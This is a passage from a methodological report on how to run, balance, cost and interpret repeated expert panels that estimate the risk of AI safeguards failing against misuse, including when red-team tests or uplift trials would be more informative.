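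The correlations can matter more than any single parameter. A panel that takes attackers very seriously might give high estimates for all four parameters, and with perfect correlation the factor for the total rises from 4.4 to 16. The effect grows with the number of parameters. With eight parameters, each with a panel standard deviation of 0.5, the total varies by a factor of about 4 if the panel effects are independent ($e^{0.5\sqrt{8}}$) and about 55 if they are perfectly correlated ($e^{0.5 \times 8}$). A panel's leanings can also cancel out, as when it expects many attempts but thinks most will come from incompetent people.

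Two panels are too few to measure how strongly a panel's estimates tend to run high or low together, but the experts' private first answers give some indication. If experts who expect more attempts also expect a larger share of them to succeed, a panel that gives a high estimate for one will probably give a high estimate for the other.

Which parameters to repeat also depends on the decision being made. A developer choosing between two sets of safeguards needs the ratio of their failure probabilities, and the other three parameters cancel out if they are the same for both. In that case, it would make sense to repeat only $f$, despite its modest share of the variance. A developer comparing the total risk with a threshold needs all four parameters.

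It is hard to rule out a whole type of parameter in advance. In Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total. Most of the estimates came from simulated panels, and the uncertainty was within panels, so disagreement between human panels could follow a different pattern.

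They also saved effort by not asking about attack steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This is reasonable because a probability of 85% can rise by a factor of only 1.18. Skipping a question about a safeguard that blocks 85% of attempts would be a mistake, because the share that gets through, 15%, could easily double or fall to 1%.

### Fixing the question, the evidence and the rules

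Before the second panel meets, the analysts should write down everything that has to stay the same, most importantly the wording of the questions. Hanea and colleagues suggest asking about frequencies where possible, so the question about $f$ might be "Out of 1,000 misuse attempts on this version of the assistant, each by a different novice, in how many would the novice get enough help to carry on with the attack?" The analysts should specify in the notes to the question how long an attempt lasts, whether the novice may buy a jailbreak, and whether opening a new account after a ban counts as part of the same attempt.

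Both panels also need the same evidence pack, with the documents in the same order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for seismic studies include a database manager among the project's staff, and a safeguard study could give someone a similar role controlling the pack. The drawback of an identical pack is that any bias it causes will affect both panels, so comparing their estimates will not reveal it. For example, some of the pilot's participants felt that the order of the challenges pushed their estimates upward.

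The pack should leave out the first panel's estimates, since the new experts might anchor on them. Murray and colleagues tested how critically an expert reads other people's numbers by giving a cybersecurity reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. But they tested only one person, and a false figure is probably easier to reject than a plausible one from a respected panel.

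Rules for excluding experts also need to be set before anyone sees the results. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, warns that experts who misread the variables, the evidence or the task can cause major discrepancies. The malware pilot dropped two people for this reason after its workshop.

The ransomware study had less obvious cases. One expert seemed to ignore the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave identical estimates at every level of AI capability for one parameter. Either could be a mistake or a considered opinion. If analysts judge these cases after seeing both panels' results, they can widen or narrow the gap, even unintentionally. It would be safer to give every expert a short comprehension test first, such as solving a made-up case, and have someone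 who cannot see the estimates apply the pass mark.

The plan should also specify the aggregation rule and the smallest acceptable panel size after dropouts. If the median is the main measure of agreement but the risk model uses the mean, the analysts should commit to reporting both.

Finally, they need to decide what counts as agreement. For the safeguard model, they might require the two estimates of $f$ to be within a factor of two of each other. Finding no statistically significant difference would not be enough, as the malware pilot showed.

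Two panels can easily pass even the factor-of-two rule by luck. If panels' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 in logs, two panels will typically differ by a factor of about three, but they will still be within a factor of two of each other 38% of the time. Five such panels would all be within a factor of two only about 1% of the time, but the rule would then be too strict for better panels. Five panels with a standard deviation of 0.5 would pass only about 13% of the time. With more than two panels, it is better to limit the estimated standard deviation.

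The criterion should also reflect how close the estimate is to a decision threshold. If a developer will release the assistant only when the expected harm is below $50 million a year, estimates of $10 million and $20 million lead to the same decision, but with a threshold of $15 million they lead to different ones.

### Safeguards that change and tests that are secret

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours to deal with newly discovered jailbreaks. Many users look for new jailbreaks and share them, so the safeguards can get weaker as well as stronger. Two panels that meet six months apart would therefore assess different systems. The evidence also goes out of date quickly, because red-team results and uplift studies apply to a particular model.

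Running the panels in parallel avoids most of this problem. The question should still name a version and a date, and say whether the experts should assume that the developer keeps fixing jailbreaks. If the second panel has to meet later, it can estimate first from the original briefing pack and then from an updated one. Its members can't forget a jailbreak that made the news in the meantime, so the analysts should at least ask them what they have heard.

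Analysts could also ask a question that stays relevant when the safeguards change. Murray and colleagues asked about several levels of AI capability, and analysts could ask about several levels of safeguard strength in the same way: "If a typical red-team member needed 10 hours to get these requests answered, in how many of 1,000 attempts would the safeguards fail? What if it took 100 hours, or 1,000?" After each update, a new red-team test would show which answer applies. Two panels could then answer the same question months apart, though their opinions of attackers might have changed. The approach also assumes that hours are a good measure of difficulty, but a novice may be able to buy a method in five minutes that the red team needed 100 hours to find.

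Developers have good reason to keep red-team results confidential, since a description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But if only one panel includes the developer's staff, the panels have different evidence even if they receive the same documents. Every expert should therefore see the same material, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and people with inside knowledge should either share it with both panels or not take part.

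An outside team that wants to repeat the study may only be able to get a public summary. To find out how much this matters, the analysts can have both panels estimate $f$ from the summary before showing them the full results. If the estimates barely change, an outside team could run a fair repeat without the full results. If they rise from 10% to 30%, a later panel that saw only the summary would be working from substantially different evidence.

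### Splitting one pool or recruiting a second

The simplest design randomly assigns 12 experts to two panels of six. Hanea and colleagues report that the usual advice is four to ten experts per panel, with a few spares in case people drop out. Panels of fewer than five are sensitive to outliers, and each person beyond 12 in a panel adds very little.

If recruited experts are split at random into two panels, a gap between the panels' estimates can come only from chance differences between the members and from what happens on each panel. But both panels share any bias in recruitment. Murray and colleagues describe their ransomware experts as a convenience sample. Two halves of such a sample could agree closely even if another team's contacts would have given a different answer.

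If a second team recruits its own pool of experts, the comparison includes variation from recruitment. This is closer to a regulator commissioning its own study, but it makes a gap between the panels' estimates harder to interpret. The second team may have found people with different knowledge, or the panels may have differed by chance, as two halves of one pool would.

Four panels, two from each pool, could help separate these explanations. If panels from the same pool agree but the pools differ, the cause is probably recruitment. If the analysts can run only two panels, drawing both from one pool is the better start. A large gap between them would already show that the estimate is unstable. If they agree, the analysts can recruit a second pool as a harder test.

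The number of available experts may determine how many panels are feasible. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people for the ransomware study, and nine accepted. At that rate, two panels of six would require about 57 invitations, and five panels about 143. The same people also tend to reappear across studies. Of the nine participants whom Murray and colleagues name in the malware pilot, three are co-authors of the ransomware study.

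Experts in such a small field read many of the same reports, so analysts should ask all panelists which sources most influenced each estimate. Agreement between two panels means less if both relied on the same red-team report.

Organizers can also recruit more widely. Fraud investigators, for example, know how persistent criminals are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports workshop participants' view that some well-calibrated generalist forecasters can compete with specialists on certain estimates. Both panels should have the same mix of backgrounds.

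### Balancing the panels and the facilitators

If four of the 12 experts specialise in jailbreaks, a random split will divide those four unevenly between the two panels more than half the time. To prevent this, the analysts can pair experts who have the same specialty and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair joins which panel. Experts from the same employer should also go to different panels where possible, and should be asked not to discuss the study until it is over.

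Pairing reduces the number of possible assignments, and the permutation test must use only those that remain. Six pairs can be split between two panels in 64 ways, compared with 924 for an unrestricted split of 12 people. Since swapping the two panels gives a gap of the same size, the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 64, or 0.03. With five pairs it is 0.06. Balanced panels are likely to agree more closely than unbalanced ones, so the result applies only to future panels with a similar mix.

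The facilitator may influence the estimates too. Hanea and colleagues know of no study of how facilitators affect group dynamics in this kind of elicitation. If each panel has its own facilitator, nobody can tell whether a difference between the panels' estimates came from the members or the facilitators. A facilitator who runs both panels can easily carry arguments from the first discussion into the second.

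With four panels, two facilitators can each run two, so differences between facilitators can be compared with differences between panels run by the same facilitator. If there are also two pools of experts, each facilitator should run one panel from each pool. This design could reveal a large facilitator effect but not a small one. Even if the facilitators made no difference, the two highest estimates would come from the same facilitator's panels one time in three.

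### Keeping first answers and adding calibration questions

Unlike in the pilot, all the experts should answer every question privately before any discussion starts. With a complete set of first answers, the analysts can see whether the panels disagreed from the beginning or began to disagree during the discussion. The analysts should keep these answers and the written reasons even if the risk model uses only the final estimates.

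If the panels disagree about $f$ and one of them does much better on calibration questions, which have known answers, that is some reason to prefer its estimate. Hanea and colleagues recommend calibration questions that have exactly the same format as the real ones and require the same kind of thinking.

Suitable questions about AI safeguards are scarce, but the analysts can create some by asking about tests that will soon finish. For example, they might ask how many of the next 20 red-team members will get ten harmful requests answered within 40 hours. Murray and colleagues similarly plan to register predictions about the results of cybersecurity uplift studies in advance. However, such questions mainly test knowledge of jailbreaks rather than of how persistent criminals are.

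Hanea and colleagues also advise having specialists help write the questions, but those specialists then can't serve on the panels, which leaves fewer experts to recruit. They cite 20 questions a day as a reasonable workload, which would be more than enough for the safeguard model's four parameters and about ten calibration questions.

### How many panels to run

The spread between panels is a standard deviation, and estimating one from a few observations is very imprecise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the estimates from $k$ panels, and the panels' errors are independent and normally distributed on the log scale, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from

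$$s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the denominators are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The last column of the table shows what this means if $s$ is 0.5, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6.

| Panels | Interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval as a factor, if the estimate is 1.6 |
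|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 1.2 to over 8 million |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 1.3 to 23 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 1.3 to 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.3 to 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.5 |

Two panels provide no useful upper limit on how much panels differ, because their estimates can easily be close by chance. This is why the calculated limit is an implausible factor of 8 million. Going from two panels to three or four narrows the interval most. With ten panels the interval is fairly narrow, but recruiting ten panels of six might take nearly 300 invitations.

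Two panels can still show that an estimate is unstable. If they put $f$ at 10% and 30%, the estimated standard deviation is 0.78 and its lower limit is 0.35. Those results would be hard to reconcile with panels that normally agree to within, say, 10%.

It may seem that the analysts could get a more precise answer by asking the same two panels more questions. Twenty questions give 20 gaps, but the same 12 people and the same two discussions produced them all. If one panel is generally pessimistic about safeguards, its pessimism will affect many of its answers. Suppose that the panel effects on any two of $m$ questions have a correlation of $r$ and that all the effects are equally large on average. The gaps then contain as much information about the typical size of a gap as

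$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r^2}$$

independent gaps. With 20 questions, this is 3.5 if $r$ is 0.5 and only 1.5 if $r$ is 0.8. The analysts cannot estimate $r$ reliably either, since they have only one pair of panels. More questions do help them find out *which* parameters the panels disagree about, but measuring how much panels vary requires more panels.

### Finding out why the panels disagree

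If the second panel puts $f$ at 30% and the first put it at 10%, the analysts should record this gap as the result of the repeat before they try to explain it. Once the panels have learned about each other's reasoning, they are no longer independent, so later agreement cannot replace the original result.

The analysts then exchange the two panels' written reasons among themselves and look for different readings of the question. If, for example, several people on the second panel counted the safeguards as failing whenever a novice got a single harmful answer, the analysts clarify the wording and ask both panels again, without revealing anyone's numbers or arguments. After giving these new estimates, the panels read each other's reasons, still without the numbers, and give a final estimate. Because the clarification and the exchange of reasons happen separately, the analysts can see how much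 each one changes the estimates.

| Stage | First panel | Second panel | Ratio | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | |
| After clarifying the wording | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 37% |
| After exchanging reasons | 12% | 18% | 1.5 | 26% |

The shares are on the log scale, and the remaining ratio of 1.5 accounts for the other 37%.

The part of the gap that closed after the clarification probably came from the wording, and a better question should prevent it next time. The part that closed after the exchange is harder to interpret, because the first panel may have learned about a market in jailbreaks that it had overlooked, or some experts may have deferred to the other panel. If the panel did learn about the market, that information belongs in the evidence pack. Asking the experts what changed their minds helps, because someone who can name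 a new fact has probably learned something. The analysts could also ask half of each panel again without showing them the other panel's reasons, since people often change their answers a little when asked twice. With three people in each half, this would be a crude check.

Disagreement that remains after both steps may come from how far the experts trust the evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the malware questions, their simulated panels differed most from the humans on the challenge called Unbreakable, estimating 51–61% where the human groups had estimated 30–39%. Human experts had questioned whether its long solve time reflected real technical difficulty, but two members of Group A who mentioned this doubt still gave different first estimates, 40% and 50%. In a safeguard study, experts might similarly disagree about whether the hours of a paid red team are good evidence about novices.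 More discussion is unlikely to settle that, but a test with novices might.

The gap could also come from how many people on each panel hold a particular view. Suppose that everyone who mentions the market in jailbreaks puts $f$ at 30% and everyone else puts it at 10%. If the first panel has one such person out of six and the second has four, their medians are 10% and 30%, even though both panels include the same two opinions. Their means are 13% and 23%.

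*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* describes a suitable aggregation method. It groups experts by their reasons and allows for closer correlation within a group, so the result depends less on how many people happen to share each view. In the example, giving the two views equal weight would produce 20% on both panels. This makes the estimate more repeatable, but the analysts have to decide which reasons belong together and whether a view with one supporter deserves as much weight as one with five. At least two people should sort the reasons independently, without seeing the estimates.

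The panelists who helped diagnose the disagreement cannot test the remedy, because they have already heard the other panel's arguments. Testing it requires two new panels, with the clearer question and the fuller evidence pack. If their estimates of $f$ still differ by a factor of three, the wording and the missing information were not the main causes.

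## What repeat panels cost and when they are worth it

If a model of AI safeguards informs a decision worth tens of millions of dollars a year, the fees for a second panel are a minor expense. Finding qualified experts is harder than funding them, and waiting a few months for their answers can cost more than the panel itself. Even a cheap repeat is poor value if no plausible second estimate would change the decision.

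### What past studies cost

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares the costs of the four levels of seismic study in words, without dollar figures, but it gives the number of people involved.

| Level | People making the judgements | Peer reviewers | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two | About two | Lowest | Shortest |
| 2 | A small team | Two or more | Somewhat above Level 1 | Slightly longer |
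| 3 | Two teams of five or more | Four to seven | Significantly above Level 2 | Significantly longer |
| 4 | Five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, on each of two subjects | Four to seven | Somewhat above Level 3 | Similar or longer |

The biggest increase in cost is from Level 2 to Level 3, which adds workshops, travel, more contracts and the difficulty of scheduling everyone. A sponsor who cannot afford a Level 3 study can add one or two of its workshops to a Level 2 study. Level 4 costs a little more than Level 3 because the facilitator also meets each expert or team separately.

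The Commission considers Levels 3 and 4 equally good for regulatory purposes, so Level 3, which is cheaper, has become the preferred choice for nuclear plants. However, only a Level 4 study collects a separate model from each expert or team, so a Level 3 study provides less material for judging how much the result depends on individual members.

A full nuclear risk assessment is much larger. According to Lorenz and Fritz, NUREG-1150 involved several hundred experts, who estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. Nobody is likely to repeat a study of that size just to check whether the estimates match.

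Most classical-model studies are far smaller. Cooke and Goossens report that most of those in their collection took one to three person-months, and that a study without calibration questions would take somewhat less. They limit each elicitation session to half a day because experts start to tire after two hours. They also advise against designs that require all the experts to meet in one place, because a late cancellation can disrupt the whole study. Parallel panels that depend on two such meetings would face this risk twice.

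In a Delphi study, experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing anonymous feedback. Lorenz and Fritz cite three to four months for three rounds. Two panels can run over the same months, but a second panel that starts after the first finishes adds another three or four.

### A budget for one more panel

For the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues paid $200 to each expert who could accept payment, or $100 an hour for the two-hour workshop. Lorenz and Fritz mention that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.

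The ransomware study required far more work, with 50 questions in each of two rounds. In the pilot, the experts spent ten minutes working individually on each question across both rounds. At that pace, 50 questions would take a little over eight hours. But the ransomware experts also gave ranges, confidence levels and written reasons, and attended a workshop, so 20 hours is a reasonable guess for a similar panel.

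The budget below is illustrative. It assumes that the questions, the evidence pack and the calibration questions already exist from the first panel.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' fees | Nine people for 20 hours at $200 an hour | $36,000 |
| Facilitation | 40 hours at $150 an hour | $6,000 |
| Recruitment and analysis | One person-month | $15,000 |
| Total | | $57,000 |

The total would be $39,000 at the pilot's hourly rate and $111,000 if the experts charged $500 an hour. Five panels at the middle rate would cost $285,000.

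An organisation that can afford five panels may still be unable to fill them. At the ransomware study's acceptance rate of nine in 43, five panels of nine would require 215 invitations. Murray and colleagues looked for people with an established record in cybersecurity or experience of similar studies, and there may not be 215 such people who could judge the effect of AI on ransomware. The acceptance rate would probably also fall if the first 43 included the people most likely to accept.

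A shorter task may not solve this. The pilot got only five complete sets of usable answers from 20 invitations, or one for every four invitations, while the ransomware study got one expert for every 4.8.

AI developers could share expert panels. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes regional studies that build one earthquake model for several sites, which local teams can refine for their own site. This avoids duplicated work and makes better use of a limited pool of experts. Estimates of how many people would attempt misuse, and how persistent they are, could similarly serve several AI companies. Five companies that split the cost of five panels would each pay for only one. Each company would still need to assess its own safeguards and judge how many attackers would move to its assistant from a better-protected one.

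### Cheaper substitutes

Some of what a second panel would show is available for less.

| Substitute | Extra cost | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting one panel into two groups | A second facilitator | The combined effect of membership and discussion | Differences between one team's recruits and another's |
| Resampling one panel's members | A few hours of analysis | Dependence on particular members | The course of the discussion, and the views of people outside the panel |
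| Repeating only the influential parameters | About $35,000 | Between-panel spread on those parameters | Spread on the others |
| Running simulated panels | Computing | Sensitivity to wording, evidence and choice of model | How far human panels would differ |

Splitting the experts into two groups is the most efficient way to repeat a panel when a study will recruit about ten people anyway. The analysts can still produce the main estimate by averaging the two groups, and that average can be even more stable than one large panel's estimate, as the earlier example of panel effects showed. The main danger is dropouts, which left the malware pilot comparing three people with two.

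Resampling can reveal a weakness that the experts' weights don't show. In the Dutch study of office rents, where one portfolio manager had all the weight, Cooke and Goossens found that removing a second manager, who had none, also changed the estimate noticeably. The method cannot give weight to one expert while giving none to a better-calibrated one. The second manager was better calibrated than the third, so the third could not get weight unless the second did too, even though the first and third together would have scored better than the first alone.

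Repeating three of the ransomware study's ten parameters would reduce the work from 50 questions to 15. If that took each expert eight hours, the fees would fall from $36,000 to $14,400. This is risky because the first panel's estimates determine which parameters look influential. If all its members overlooked the market in jailbreaks, they may have given a narrow range for a parameter to which a second panel would give a wide range. Adding one or two of the other parameters at random would reduce this risk somewhat.

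Simulated panels can expose ambiguous questions, as the ransom example showed, but they imitate a change of experts poorly. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced GPT-5.1's five security specialists with five identical "superforecaster" roles, its malware estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points, far less than the gap between the two human groups. Switching to a different model is more informative and need not cost much. Two openly available models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted benchmark scores about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 did.

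### Whether a second panel could change the decision

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their cyberattack models for decisions at this stage. But a decision may depend only on whether a number is above or below a threshold, and two panels can then disagree widely without changing the decision, as long as both estimates fall on the same side.

Gross disproportion is one rule that creates such a threshold. Under this rule, an organisation must adopt a safeguard unless the cost greatly exceeds the benefit. If $\Delta p$ is the yearly probability of a disaster that the safeguard removes, $H$ is the harm and $F$ is the disproportion factor, the most the organisation must spend each year is

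$$C_{\max} = F \times \Delta p \times H.$$

With $F = 1$ this would be an ordinary cost-benefit test. A higher factor favours safety.

Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of harm and the factor is 3. (All the figures here are invented.) One panel estimates that a safeguard removes a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which gives a ceiling of $30 million a year. A second panel estimates 1 in 1,000, which gives a ceiling of $300 million. If the safeguard costs $20 million a year, it is required under both estimates, and if it costs $400 million, it is required under neither. The tenfold disagreement changes the decision only if the cost falls between the two ceilings, as $60 million would.

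The factor is a matter of judgement, and changing it can settle the disagreement. With a factor of 10, the lower ceiling rises to $100 million, so the $60 million safeguard would be required under either estimate. People who cannot agree on the factor should probably discuss it before paying for more risk estimates.

An organisation can use the same rule to decide whether to commission a second panel. The table assumes that the first panel has estimated a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000, and that the natural logarithms of panels' estimates have a standard deviation of 1, which means two panels typically differ by a factor of three.

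| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Risk reduction that would justify it | Verdict from the first panel | Chance that a second panel reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.67 in 10,000 | Required | 3% |
| $60 million | 2 in 10,000 | Required | 13% |
| $200 million | 6.7 in 10,000 | Required | 39% |
| $400 million | 13 in 10,000 | Not required | 42% |

A second panel is most likely to give a different verdict when the first estimate is close to the threshold. For the $20 million safeguard, it would almost certainly confirm the decision.

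Which parameter to repeat depends on whether the decision concerns the risk removed or the risk that remains. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster without safeguards is 1 in 1,000, and two panels estimate the blocking probability $b$ at 90% and 99%. Their estimates of the remaining risk differ tenfold, but the safeguard justifies spending at most $270 million a year by the first estimate and $297 million by the second. The panels therefore practically agree on whether to install it, and a repeat should concentrate on the number of attackers or their chance of success. The disagreement about $b$ becomes important if the organisation is considering a second safeguard against attacks that get past the first. Even a perfect second safeguard would justify at most $30 million a year by the first panel's estimate and $3 million by the second's.

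### What a third panel would add

Suppose the first two panels give estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the organisation is considering a third because they disagree about the $60 million safeguard. If it treats the panels as equally credible and takes the arithmetic mean, the estimate is 5.5 in 10,000 and the ceiling is $165 million, so it should already install the safeguard. Even if the third panel estimated that the safeguard removed no risk, the mean would be 3.7 in 10,000 and the ceiling $110 million. The third panel therefore could not reverse this decision, although it could reverse one about a safeguard that costs $150 million.

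Other aggregation rules give the third panel more influence. A third estimate would reverse the decision if it were below 2 in 10,000 under the median, or below 0.8 in 10,000 under the geometric mean. The organisation therefore has to choose its rule before it can tell whether the panel is worth buying.

The value of another panel is roughly the chance that it corrects a wrong decision, multiplied by the gain from correcting it, minus the cost of the panel and of any delay. If the lower estimate is right, the $60 million safeguard costs $30 million a year more than the rule requires. A 0.2% chance of avoiding one year of that excess would justify a $57,000 panel, but under the arithmetic mean the chance is zero here. A panel can also introduce mistakes by persuading an organisation to drop a safeguard it needs.

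The delay can matter much more than the fees. Waiting three months before installing the $60 million safeguard saves $15 million, but adds $25 million of expected harm if the higher estimate is right, or $2.5 million if the lower one is. An organisation can avoid this gamble by running its panels in parallel or by installing the safeguard temporarily while the next panel works.

### When to buy a test or a trial instead

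Another panel adds another opinion, so it is most useful when nobody can measure the quantity. Researchers can measure some parts of a risk model. The malware pilot told its experts to assume that criminals had access to a language model's capabilities, but a direct test of the safeguards could provide evidence about how likely that access is. An uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't, could provide evidence about how likely criminals are to succeed once they have access. Murray and colleagues hope that such studies, along with better benchmarks, will make risk models less dependent on expert elicitation.

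Suppose two panels put the probability that safeguards fail at 10% and 30%. A developer could recruit 40 novices and give each of them a week to get past the safeguards. About four would succeed if the first panel is right, and about 12 if the second is. If the developer sided with the second panel whenever eight or more succeeded, it would pick the wrong panel about 5% of the time. Paying 40 people for 40 hours each at $50 an hour would cost $80,000. The test would cost not much more than a third panel and give a much clearer answer.

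Very reliable safeguards are more expensive to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 gets through, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts with none getting through. At $2,000 per attempt, the test would cost $6 million. That might be reasonable for a safeguard that costs $60 million a year, but most developers would look for cheaper evidence. Paid novices may give up sooner than people who really want to cause harm, so the test could underestimate the true failure rate.

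A trial can also reveal an error that several panels share. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues studied, novices with language models did worse than both the median superforecaster and the median virologist had expected. A second panel of either kind would probably have overestimated the novices too.

Panels have an advantage over trials for estimating quantities that no laboratory can reproduce, such as how many criminals would take up ransomware if AI made it easier. They can also consider systems that do not exist yet. Murray and colleagues asked about AI systems that could solve benchmark tasks the models of the time could not, but researchers cannot run a trial of such a system until someone has built it.
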